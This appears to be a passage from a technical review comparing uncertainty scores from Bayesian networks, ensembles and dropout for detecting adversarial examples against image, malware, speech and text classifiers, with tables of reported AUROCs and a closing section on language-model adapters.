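A detector can also learn the direction by training on adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) trained such a detector on the outputs of a Bayesian network's hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images from PGD differed most from clean ones in layers near the output, while those from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the classifier, differed most in layers near the input. A detector trained on one of these attacks may therefore rely on the wrong layers to detect the other.

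### Fooling one network or the average

Posterior samples can reveal an attack only if it fails on some of them. That depends partly on whether the attacker targets one network or the averaged prediction.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked the average. They trained four Bayesian networks on handwritten digits, one with Monte Carlo dropout and three with other approximations to the posterior, and adapted the fast gradient attack to them. The loss of the averaged prediction is $J(\bar p) = -\log \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,y}$, where $p_{t,y}$ is the probability that sample $t$ gives the correct class $y$. Differentiating it gives

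$$\nabla_x J(\bar p) = \frac{\sum_t p_{t,y}\,\nabla_x J(p_t)}{\sum_t p_{t,y}}$$

The attack weights each sample's gradient in proportion to the probability that the sample still gives the correct class. Repeating this step would therefore concentrate the attack on the samples that earlier steps had not fooled, which should tend to remove the disagreement that mutual information measures. Rawat and colleagues took only one step, using 100 samples.

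Predictive entropy, variation ratio and mutual information all rose as the attack grew stronger. They also rose for images that Rawat and colleagues had made to fool a separate, ordinary network. The study plots these averages without reporting AUROCs, so its results don't show which score detects attacks best. Random noise raised uncertainty in much the same way, although accuracy fell more slowly. Rawat and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the training data. The similarity also means that a detector using these scores could flag harmless noise as an attack.

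Schweighofer and colleagues attacked a single member of the ensemble and found that the best score depended on the attack. Predictive entropy and expected entropy did better than the scores that measure disagreement against the fast gradient attack, but the disagreement scores did best against PGD. PGD lowered the attacked network's entropy but slightly raised the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction.

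An invented example with two classes and ten networks shows how these results can arise. Entropies and mutual information are in nats.

| Predictions | Entropy of the attacked network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image: all ten give the correct class 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| One network fooled: it gives the wrong class 0.999, the other nine give it 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.659 | 0.108 |
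| All ten fooled: each gives the wrong class 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

An attack that fools one network lowers that network's entropy but raises both ensemble scores, while an attack that fools all ten lowers predictive entropy and leaves no disagreement to detect. In the middle row, the average still favours the correct class, so a company that classified by the ensemble's average would get the right answer without a detector. Detection is useful in that case only if the company uses the fooled network's label and checks it against the other nine.

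Schweighofer and colleagues expect that attacking the average would give fairly similar results, because images that fool one network often fool others of similar design. Smith and Gal's results give some reason to doubt this. Their iterative attacks targeted the dropout network itself, and its predictive entropy fell sharply. Mutual information still worked to some extent, so the attacks had not removed all the disagreement.

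### Malware and the variety of the samples

Android malware resembles text in that an attacker has to make discrete edits and keep the program working. Doan and colleagues represented each app as a list of yes-or-no features and classified it as harmless or malicious. One attack altered real apps under constraints meant to keep them working and plausible. Others, including a version of PGD and an attack named after Grosse, changed only the list of features and didn't have to produce a working app. The budget in the table limits the total change to the features. Each pair of AUROCs gives predictive entropy first and mutual information second, from ten posterior samples. The single network has only entropy.

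| Attack | Budget | Single network | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble | SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real apps | 30 | 0.696 | 0.756 / 0.679 | 0.632 / 0.766 | 0.936 / 0.938 | 0.980 / 0.985 |
| Real apps | 90 | 0.527 | 0.705 / 0.631 | 0.774 / 0.747 | 0.875 / 0.892 | 0.968 / 0.973 |
| PGD | 30 | 0.136 | 0.149 / 0.177 | 0.157 / 0.186 | 0.722 / 0.745 | 0.970 / 0.976 |
| PGD | 90 | 0.122 | 0.144 / 0.159 | 0.147 / 0.168 | 0.511 / 0.543 | 0.973 / 0.979 |
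| Grosse | 5 | 0.688 | 0.861 / 0.902 | 0.697 / 0.840 | 0.891 / 0.962 | 0.963 / 0.974 |

In the AUROCs that Doan and colleagues list for Android and PDF attacks, mutual information's was higher than predictive entropy's in 49 of 56 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions came from the attack on real apps, the most realistic of the Android attacks. With dropout, entropy had the higher AUROC at every budget of that attack.

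The sampling method often mattered more than the score. Against PGD with a budget of 30, replacing dropout with SVGD, which pushes the samples apart during training, raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.177 to 0.976. Switching from entropy to mutual information raised AUROC by at most 0.032 against PGD, but by as much as 0.18 elsewhere. SVGD did less well on malicious PDF files, where mutual information reached 0.821 at one budget and 0.926 at a slightly larger one.

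Doan and colleagues attribute SVGD's success to the diversity of its samples. They measured diversity on altered apps as the average KL divergence from each sample's prediction to the mean prediction. SVGD had the highest value, followed by the ensemble. This average is the mutual information, so the measurement confirms that SVGD gives altered malware high mutual information, as the AUROCs already suggest. It doesn't independently show that diversity causes SVGD's success.

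These AUROCs are hard to compare with results on text because Doan and colleagues compared altered malware with harmless apps. The two groups differed in what the programs did as well as in whether they had been altered. Malware made up only about a tenth of the dataset, and a network might be less sure of it even before an attack. Unaltered malware would have been a useful control. A comparable test on film reviews would compare altered negative reviews with unaltered positive ones.

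The study is also unclear about which network each attack targeted. Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target model completely. But for the attack on real apps, they started from malware that the base network had detected, and they don't say whether they repeated the attack against every Bayesian network. If they reused one set of altered apps, SVGD was tested on attacks designed for another network, which are easier to detect than attacks designed for SVGD itself.

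An earlier and broader study, *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (2021), had less encouraging results. Li, Qiu and colleagues combined four kinds of Android malware detector with six ways of estimating confidence, including dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. Uncertainty helped when apps came from a new source or a later period, but they found it ineffective for detecting adversarial malware.

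The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Doan and colleagues also found that dropout and variational inference failed badly against PGD, and that the ensemble did little better than guessing at the largest budget. They are more optimistic mainly because of SVGD, which the earlier study did not include.

### Speech, where entropy did better

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a small system that recognises spoken sequences of digits. At each moment in a recording, a neural network gives probabilities for 95 speech states, and a decoder uses them to find the most likely sequence of digits. They used PGD to make the system output a sequence they had chosen. They drew five samples each for the ensemble and a variational network, and 100 for dropout.

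The table gives AUROCs for 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial recordings. The first figure in each cell is for an attack that could change the audio signal by up to 0.05, and the second is for a weaker attack limited to 0.02. The KL score compares each posterior sample with the next one drawn.

| Network | Variance | KL between samples | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 0.989 / 0.997 |
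| Deep ensemble | 0.455 / 0.461 | 0.892 / 0.624 | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.990 / 0.996 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.637 / 0.937 | 0.443 / 0.578 | 0.498 / 0.411 | 0.978 / 0.991 |
| Variational | 0.667 / 0.489 | 0.777 / 0.448 | 0.794 / 0.462 | 0.988 / 0.998 |

Entropy never fell below 0.978. Mutual information narrowly beat it once, with the ensemble, but was close to guessing or worse with dropout. The ordinary network's entropy was about as good as any score from several samples, so repeated predictions did not improve detection. They did weaken the attack, which produced the attacker's chosen digits far less accurately on the three sampled networks than on the ordinary one.

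Däubener and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each score on clean recordings and flagged values that were improbable under it, whether high or low. An AUROC below 0.5, such as 0.411, therefore means that adversarial recordings tended to lie closer to the centre of the curve than clean ones. Reversing the score's sign would not help, because the detector would then flag typical recordings. The method needs no adversarial examples and no assumption about whether attacks raise or lower the score, but it could work poorly for a score whose clean values don't follow a bell curve.

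Several features of speech may favour entropy. Däubener and colleagues used the highest entropy at any moment in the recording, so one uncertain moment was enough to flag it. The attacker only needed the decoder to output the digits they wanted, and had no reason to make the network confident at every moment. A text classifier normally gives one prediction for a whole review, so an attacker only has to make the classifier confident in that prediction.

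The attack also targeted a single posterior sample. In preliminary tests, averaging the gradient over several samples made the attack weaker, contrary to earlier findings on images. Däubener and colleagues suspect this is due to the decoder, which favours sequences that are consistent over time. But targeting a single sample can't explain the success of entropy on the ordinary network, which has only one set of weights to attack.

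A follow-up study, *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), dropped posterior sampling. It tested modern speech recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with between 32 and 21,128 possible output tokens. It used the entropy of each prediction and the KL divergence between consecutive predictions, along with simpler features such as the highest probability. Altered audio should make these predictions fluctuate more than normal speech does. The average AUROC was 0.99 for distinguishing altered audio from clean recordings and 0.97 for distinguishing it from noisy ones. KL divergence here measures how one network's predictions change over time, so these results are not evidence that comparing posterior samples works.

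### How much the choice of disagreement score matters

Schweighofer and colleagues also tested their ensembles on unattacked images that differed from the training data. They paired each training dataset with others, making 16 pairs, and measured how well each score detected the unfamiliar images. Scores of total or aleatoric uncertainty, such as predictive entropy, beat the disagreement scores on all but one pair. On damaged versions of familiar images, the disagreement scores did better at intermediate levels of damage and about equally well at the highest. A review with two swapped synonyms is probably more like a slightly damaged photograph than one from another dataset. That would favour the disagreement scores, but it is only an analogy.

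Which disagreement score is used seems to matter less. Mutual information, reverse mutual information and expected pairwise KL gave similar rankings of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On photographs from another dataset, most scores' rankings had little in common, but the rankings from these three were still among the most closely related.

Variance can also rank inputs in nearly the same order as mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities, which gives the same ranking as their variance. On genomic data, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was 0.86 to 0.98 for Bayesian networks and ensembles, and 0.85 to 0.98 for dropout. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so without ties a value of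 0.86 means the scores rank 93% of pairs in the same order.

The speech results show that this agreement can't be relied on. With the same ensemble and the same recordings, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.993 and variance only 0.455. The bell-curve test may be partly responsible, since it depends on the shape of each score's distribution as well as its ranking. Variance also gives little weight to changes in improbable classes, and most of the 95 speech states are improbable at any given moment.

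## What has been measured on text classifiers

The fullest test of posterior samples on adversarial text is the work on ADDMU, a detector that Yin and colleagues built in 2022 from two scores. One is the variance of the softmax output across dropout passes. The other needs no posterior samples and measures how stable a prediction is when the detector hides random words. Softmax variance was worse than the classifier's own confidence at detecting most ordinary attacks on BERT, but better at detecting attacks that left BERT confidently wrong.

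### How ADDMU scores a text

To compute the masking score, ADDMU replaces random tokens with BERT's mask symbol, classifies the result and repeats this with new random choices. If $y$ is the class predicted for the original text $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the masked versions, the score is

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - p_y(x_i)\big) = \big(1 - p_y(x)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_y(x) - p_y(x_i)\big)$$

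The right-hand side splits the score into two parts. The first bracket is how unsure the classifier was before any masking, which is equivalent to the maximum softmax probability baseline. The remaining sum is the average confidence lost to masking.

For SST-2, AG News and Yelp, Yin and colleagues used 100 masked versions of each text, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the tokens masked. For the short sentences of SNLI, they used 25 versions with 10% masked. A clean review usually contains several clues to its sentiment and can lose some of them, whereas a wrong prediction may depend on a few planted words. They call the score computed from the masked versions "data uncertainty", but it isn't aleatoric uncertainty, because a clear sentence can score high if its meaning depends on one word.

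Variance and the masking score have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean reference texts that score at least as high. If three reference texts in 100 have at least as much variance as the text under test, its p-value is 0.03. The reference texts come from the training set, and classifiers tend to be more confident on their training texts, so new clean texts may get p-values that are too small.

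ADDMU then combines the two p-values by Fisher's method, which multiplies them:

$$\log q = \log q_{\text{variance}} + \log q_{\text{masking}}$$

A low product $q$ of the two p-values suggests that a text is adversarial. If the two p-values are independent for clean texts, $-2\log q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is $q(1 - \log q)$. Two p-values of 0.05 therefore combine to 0.017. But if the two scores always rose and fell together, the second would add no evidence, and the combined p-value should still be 0.05.

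Yin and colleagues don't discuss this assumption, and it probably fails. Both scores tend to rise near the decision boundary, and for BERT the variance is itself an average over masked copies of the text. This hardly affects their results, because they set the threshold by the false positive rate they allow, so only the ranking of texts by $q$ matters. But the combined p-value probably can't be read as the real probability of a false alarm.

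### Attacks that leave the classifier confident

To check whether detectors only find texts near the decision boundary, Yin and colleagues made the attacks keep searching after the label had flipped. A far-boundary adversarial input has to meet the usual constraints and also satisfy

$$p\big(f(x^*) \mid x^*\big) \ge \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ for SST-2, Yelp and AG News and 0.7 for SNLI. They chose these values so that adversarial and clean texts would have about the same average confidence. One of their examples is a post about American football in which the Steelers "still rock". Changing "rock" to "trembles" flipped the prediction with a probability of 57%. Changing "still" to "again" as well raised the probability to 95%.

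The extra confidence makes attacks only slightly harder to produce. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and it needed 14% more queries. Crowd workers rated how well the attacks preserved meaning at 3.96 out of 5 for ordinary attacks on SST-2 and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. On Yelp, the ratings were 4.11 and 4.08.

The table gives the percentage of TextFooler's texts that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the classifier. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary attacks and the second is for far-boundary attacks. RDE is Yoo and colleagues' detector based on the density of the training data. FGWS swaps rare words for common synonyms and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, a language model, predicts the text.

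| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.0 / 31.2 | 95.2 / 82.0 | 73.9 / 66.0 | 56.7 / 26.8 |
| RDE | 62.9 / 31.9 | 96.0 / 71.9 | 72.0 / 31.5 | 46.3 / 43.1 |
| FGWS | 62.9 / 61.8 | 83.0 / 84.8 | 67.1 / 72.2 | 48.5 / 52.1 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 / 41.9 | 76.1 / 83.3 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 40.2 / 44.1 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 / 62.0 | 99.2 / 97.5 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 68.9 / 53.6 |

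On SST-2 and SNLI, maximum softmax probability caught about half as many far-boundary attacks as regular ones. FGWS and perplexity mostly did better on far-boundary attacks, probably because an attacker has to change more words to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, and both detectors respond to unusual words. On SST-2, FGWS came within 0.2 points of ADDMU against far-boundary attacks. Yin and colleagues' separate breakdown of ADDMU's parts gives ADDMU 59.4% on the same test, which would put it slightly behind FGWS. Across all thresholds, ADDMU was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.880 compared with 0.779 for FGWS.

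Yin and colleagues write that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance under far-boundary attacks, which is true of its AUROC but not of the share of attacks it detects. That share fell by more than a fifth on SNLI, and from 73.3% to 50.5% against TextBugger on SST-2. Crowd workers judged that the edits had reversed the sentiment of some of the texts ADDMU missed, so those texts were no longer adversarial.

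They also describe RDE and a nearest-neighbour detector of their own as worse than random guessing on far-boundary inputs, because their F1 scores fell below 50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are really adversarial. A detector that guesses at a 10% false positive rate flags 10% of the adversarial texts too. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 50%, so

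$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.17$$

Guessing therefore gives an F1 of 17, and RDE's F1 of 45.0 on SST-2 is far above that. RDE's AUROC in the same test was 0.815. Maximum softmax probability fell to the level of guessing once, when it caught 10.2% of the far-boundary texts from the Pruthi attack on SNLI. RDE fell to that level when the classifier was a small recurrent network instead of BERT, with an F1 of 15.6 against ordinary TextFooler attacks, compared with 93.7 for ADDMU.

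### What the dropout passes add

Only the variance score uses posterior samples, so ADDMU's overall results don't show how much the samples help. Yin and colleagues also tested each part of ADDMU alone. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting TextFooler attacks on BERT, again with ordinary attacks first and far-boundary attacks second.

| Score | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
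| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.819 | 0.975 / 0.915 | 0.906 / 0.871 | 0.836 / 0.751 |
| Variance alone | 0.859 / 0.854 | 0.945 / 0.965 | 0.901 / 0.891 | 0.891 / 0.870 |
| Masking alone | 0.878 / 0.845 | 0.983 / 0.975 | 0.906 / 0.884 | 0.856 / 0.782 |
| Both combined | 0.888 / 0.873 | 0.986 / 0.978 | 0.916 / 0.897 | 0.897 / 0.875 |

Dropout would do little to help a defender using BERT detect ordinary attacks, except on SNLI. On AG News, adding variance to the masking score raised the AUROC by only 0.003, and variance alone did worse than the probability from a single prediction, which requires no extra computation.

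Across four attacks and four datasets, variance alone had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability in six of 16 comparisons with ordinary attacks and in all 16 with far-boundary attacks. On SST-2, variance detected 51.9% of TextFooler's ordinary texts and 54.4% of its far-boundary texts, while the detection rate of maximum softmax probability fell from 64.0% to 31.2%. If variance measured only closeness to the boundary, its detection rate should have fallen too. This is the best evidence that disagreement between posterior samples provides information about adversarial text that confidence doesn't.

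Part of this resilience may come from averaging BERT's variance over masked copies, since the same kind of averaging improved other detectors. On SST-2, the paper's nearest-neighbour detector caught 20.7% of TextFooler's far-boundary texts on its own and 50.5% with its score averaged over masked copies.

The RoBERTa experiments avoid this problem because their variance came from 20 dropout passes on the unmasked text. They also used BERT's standard dropout rate of 0.1, which is closer to what the theory of Monte Carlo dropout assumes. Variance outperformed maximum softmax probability in 15 of 16 comparisons on SST-2 and AG News, including all eight with far-boundary attacks. Against TextFooler on AG News, variance scored 0.976 and maximum softmax probability 0.972 on ordinary texts, while on far-boundary texts they scored 0.935 and 0.876. Dropout variance therefore helps even without masking,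 and it helps most when the classifier is confidently wrong.

These attacks targeted only the prediction made with dropout switched off. A wrong prediction made with a probability of 0.9 may become much less certain once dropout removes some units, just as an image that fools one member of an ensemble may not fool the rest. Yin and colleagues did not test an attacker who also tries to keep the variance low.

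Tuning may also have favoured ADDMU, because Yin and colleagues chose its settings on attacked examples, while RDE and FGWS were run with the settings from their original papers. Some tests were also small. The Pruthi attack on SST-2 yielded only 90 far-boundary texts, so ADDMU's 56.2% detection rate on them has a standard error of about five percentage points.

On SNLI, combining the scores sometimes made detection worse. Variance alone detected 60.7% of the far-boundary texts from the Pruthi attack and masking alone detected 13.9%, but the combination detected only 44.9%. Fisher's method gives both p-values equal weight, even when one is nearly useless. Yin and colleagues suggest that SNLI needs a more careful way of altering the text. Masking "running" in "a kid is running" can change the right answer for a clean pair of sentences, so the model can lose as much confidence on a clean pair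 as on an adversarial one.

Variance may also help choose examples for adversarial training. Yin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler on SST-2, divided the 11,199 resulting texts into four groups by variance and masking score, and retrained BERT on each group. Retraining on the texts with high variance and low masking scores cut TextFooler's success rate from 94.3% to 85.1%, while retraining on all 11,199 texts cut it only to 87.4%.

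### Mutual information and entropy on text

A literature search found no study that computes mutual information, predictive entropy and KL divergence between posterior samples on the same attacked texts. The nearest equivalent to Smith and Gal's comparison on photographs is a test in which Yin and colleagues compared variance with a single softmax probability.

The gap exists even though the methods are familiar. Hu and colleagues note that researchers often compute mutual information from ensembles of language models. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) attacked a Bayesian text classifier with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE. The classifier was a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with random attention weights, and more attacks failed against it than against ordinary ALBERT. The study did not try to detect the successful attacks. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting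 Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, list Bayesian uncertainty among the methods for detecting adversarial images, but the image method they adapted to BERT instead estimates how quickly the number of neighbours around a text grows with distance in each of BERT's 12 layers.

The comparison would take little compute, because the dropout passes used for ADDMU's variance already produce all the probabilities needed to calculate the other scores. Softmax variance approximates mutual information, so Yin and colleagues' results are a rough guide to what to expect. The main difference is that variance rises much more than mutual information as a text gets closer to the boundary. Mutual information might therefore be worse than variance at detecting ordinary attacks, which leave texts near the boundary, and about as good at detecting far-boundary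 attacks, where the classifier is similarly confident on clean and adversarial texts. This is a guess from the formulas that can only be tested on attacked text.

### KL divergence between two classifiers

*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a KL-based detector that compares two classifiers trained separately for the same task, a convolutional network (TextCNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). Both are older and much smaller than BERT. The detector flags a text if the two networks predict different labels, or if the KL divergence from one prediction to the other reaches a threshold. This divergence is a single term of the expected pairwise KL, but the two networks are too different to be samples from one posterior.

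Comparing only the two networks' labels would miss many attacks, because a text that fools one network often fools the other. On a dataset of news stories, 54% of the texts that TextBugger altered to fool TextCNN also fooled the LSTM, compared with 31% on long IMDB film reviews.

The KL divergence between two networks can flag an attack even when both predict the same label. In one example, an attack reworded praise for an "appealingly juvenile trifle" as "a delightful childish trifle", and both networks classified the new version as negative. TextCNN gave that label a probability of 0.966 and the LSTM gave it 0.681. The divergence from TextCNN to the LSTM is 0.261 nats, above the threshold of 0.111, so the detector flags the text. The divergence in the other direction is 0.473 nats, so a threshold only makes sense if the order of the networks is fixed.

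Averaged over three attacks and three datasets, the divergence test caught 82% of the adversarial texts aimed at TextCNN and 83% of those aimed at the LSTM. Comparing labels alone caught 60% and 65%. Dong and colleagues report false positive rates of 26% and 21% for the divergence test, but they define these as the share of flagged texts that were clean. Since their tests mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, the divergence test must have flagged roughly 29% and 22% of the clean texts, compared with about 8% and 6% for label comparison. It therefore raises the share of clean texts flagged by about as many percentage points as the share of adversarial texts caught. That is a poor trade-off on a website where adversarial posts are rare, because most of the extra flags would fall on clean posts.

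The threshold may explain some of the false alarms. Dong and colleagues set it using only clean texts, choosing the value that best separated those the classifier got wrong from those it got right. The detector is therefore tuned to find any mistake. *SEPP* (2021), which compares a classifier's probabilities with those of several others, shows the same effect. An altered film review that fooled a convolutional network produced large gaps between the network's prediction and those of BERT, RoBERTa and other models, but so did an unaltered review that the network got wrong.

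Dong and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector. They changed TextBugger to look for edits that both fooled the classifier and lowered the divergence. On IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against TextCNN alone and 97% against the LSTM alone, but only 6.5% against the pair. As with posterior samples, a second model helps more when it differs from the first. When they paired the LSTM with a BiLSTM, which is much the same except that it reads the text in both directions, the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time.

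The detector is the first stage of a system that repairs flagged texts instead of rejecting them. The most successful version paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, and repeats this until enough paraphrases get the same label. It gave the correct label to 77% of the adversarial texts on average. In a separate test on news stories, repair gave the correct label to 81% to 85% of the clean texts that the detector had flagged by mistake, which makes false alarms less harmful. But the system could generate up to 650 paraphrases of a single text, so repair can take far more computation than detection.

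### Two newer detectors without posterior samples

RTD-Guard, the 2026 detector from Zhu and colleagues, uses a model called ELECTRA. During pretraining, ELECTRA learned to spot which tokens in a sentence another model had replaced, which is close to the job of spotting an attacker's word swaps. RTD-Guard works as follows:

1. Classify the text and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Have ELECTRA rate how out of place each token is.
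3. Mask the five worst tokens and classify the text again.
4. Flag the text if the squared change in the recorded probability exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, TextFooler-style edits changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT classified the story as world news instead of science and technology, with a probability of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked the odd words, BERT again classified it as science and technology, with a probability of 0.96.

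RTD-Guard's AUROC was between 0.965 and 0.989 in 12 tests covering four word-level attacks on AG News, IMDB and Yelp. Its results are comparable with ADDMU's only for TextFooler on AG News, where RTD-Guard scored 0.984 and ADDMU 0.986. Another detector, RDE, had almost the same AUROC there in both studies (0.971 and 0.970), so the test texts were probably of similar difficulty. On Yelp, RDE scored 0.963 in Zhu and colleagues' study of RTD-Guard but 0.896 in Yin and colleagues' study of ADDMU, so RTD-Guard may have scored higher than ADDMU there because its test texts were easier.

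Zhu and colleagues left out character-level attacks, reasoning that spell-checkers often filter them. They also warn that RTD-Guard needs a version of ELECTRA trained for the language of the text.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) measures changes inside the classifier instead of changes in its output. GPS uses the gradient of the loss to rank words by their importance to the prediction, then masks the top 20 one at a time and measures how far each mask moves the text's embedding. A small recurrent network uses the resulting sequence of importance and movement values to classify the text as adversarial or clean. On average, masking moved the embeddings of adversarial texts 1.9 times as far as those of clean texts.

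The recurrent network has to learn from labelled adversarial texts. Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 balanced training examples for each of 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and GPS's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, averaging about 88%. The five results below 85% were all for BERT-Attack, whose replacement words fit their context well. A detector can perform much worse on an attack it wasn't trained on. One trained on DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, had an F1 of 0.943 on that attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

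Tuck and Verma compare GPS with two other complex detectors but not with the simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, so any advantage over it remains unproven. That baseline might have done well in their test. With RoBERTa on AG News, GPS identified TextFooler's texts with an accuracy of 88.7%. In Yin and colleagues' test with the same dataset, attack and type of classifier, maximum softmax probability caught 93.5% at a 10% false positive rate, or an accuracy of about 92%. The classifiers and texts differed, so this doesn't prove that GPS is worse.

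The detectors differ more in the compute they need than in accuracy. In the table, the classifier's ordinary prediction counts as one pass. For ADDMU, we assumed that each of the 10 masked copies received 10 dropout passes.

| Detector | Passes through the classifier | Other models | Access to the classifier | Use of adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | None | Probabilities | None |
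| Dropout variance, RoBERTa | 21 | None | Control of dropout | Choosing settings |
| ADDMU, BERT | 201 | None | Control of dropout | Choosing settings |
| Two-model KL | 1 | A second classifier | Probabilities | None |
| GPS | 21, plus one for gradients | A small recurrent network | Gradients and embeddings | Training |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | ELECTRA | Probabilities | None |

GPS needs less computation if it masks five words instead of 20 or more, and this lowered its performance by less than 2%. Zhu and colleagues' BERT classifier took 8.9 seconds to label 2,444 news items once, and RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds in total. At the classifier's speed, ADDMU would need about half an hour if no time were saved by running passes together. Access matters as much as time for anyone who rents a classifier through a commercial service. The service may return probabilities, which is enough for RTD-Guard,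 but customers usually can't switch on dropout or read gradients.

Neither of the two newer detectors has been tested on far-boundary attacks, where dropout variance helped most. GPS could be vulnerable to them because Tuck and Verma justify it on the assumption that adversarial texts lie near the decision boundary. RTD-Guard might do better, because the probability of a wrong prediction can drop more from 0.95 than from 0.54, so masking the right words would produce a larger score. But attackers usually change more words to reach such high confidence, and RTD-Guard masks only five tokens.

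## Large language models and adversarial prompts

A text classifier produces one list of probabilities per text, but a large language model produces one for each token it generates. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence all apply to a single step, so a detector has to combine the values from hundreds of steps into one score.

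The attacks also differ. Many adversarial prompts, commonly called jailbreaks, are meant to elicit an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. The model can give such an answer without error or uncertainty, so the reasons to expect disagreement over altered film reviews may not apply here.

### Adapters as posterior samples

Training several full language models is expensive, so ensembles usually consist of low-rank adapters, small trainable corrections to one fixed model. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) tested 16 adapters on an image model with 87 million parameters. The adapters increased the parameter count by only 12%, whereas using 16 full copies of the model would multiply it by 16.

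*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) treats LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B as posterior samples. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights instead of zero, so training penalises large changes to those weights. The paper reports predictive entropy and mutual information for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token.

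In one example, "The color of the sky is" has several good continuations, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about how to continue "Large language models are" is epistemic for a model whose training text predates the term.

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, trained five adapters together to search for better solutions to mathematical problems. In pilot runs, the adapters became nearly identical within two or three rounds of training, and mutual information fell below 0.001. Young predicts this kind of collapse. Riaz and colleagues prevented it by rewarding the adapters for responding to different features of the input, which kept mutual information 1,000 to 10,000 times as high. But such a reward can also preserve disagreement unrelated to gaps in the model's knowledge.

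### From tokens to a whole answer

Suppose there are $M$ adapters. Let $p_{m,i}$ be the probabilities that adapter $m$ gives for the token at position $i$, after reading the prompt and all earlier tokens, and let $\bar p_i$ be their average. The mutual information at that position is

$$I_i = H(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_{m,i})$$

This is the single-label formula with the vocabulary in place of the classes. Entropy can reach 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but mutual information still can't exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 nats for five adapters.

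The simplest way to score a whole answer is to add up its per-token values. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library, does this for mutual information, reverse mutual information and expected pairwise KL. A sum grows with the length of the answer, so many detectors divide by the number of tokens. Riaz and colleagues average the mutual information of only the 7% of tokens where it is highest. Much of the code their model writes consists of brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the adapters always agree, so averaging over every token would obscure differences at the few informative positions. They call 7% a rough choice based on earlier work in which 4% to 12% of tokens were highly uncertain.

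Three invented answers show how much the choice matters. All values are in nats.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Mean of top 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens: seven at 0.5, the rest at 0.001 | 3.59 | 0.036 | 0.5 |
| 100 tokens, all at 0.036 | 3.60 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 tokens, all at 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The sum ranks the long answer first, although the adapters disagree least on that answer on average. The mean can't distinguish the first two answers. Averaging the top tokens picks out the first answer, but it would also pick out a harmless answer that contains a few unfamiliar names.

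The sums in the table also exceed 1.61, the most anyone could learn about which of five adapters wrote a text. This happens because the formula treats all the adapters as equally plausible at every position, even after earlier tokens have made some unlikely. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the contradiction by assuming that the model draws new weights for each token. The sum then equals, on average, the mutual information for the whole prompt, which is impossible to compute directly because it covers every answer the model could write.

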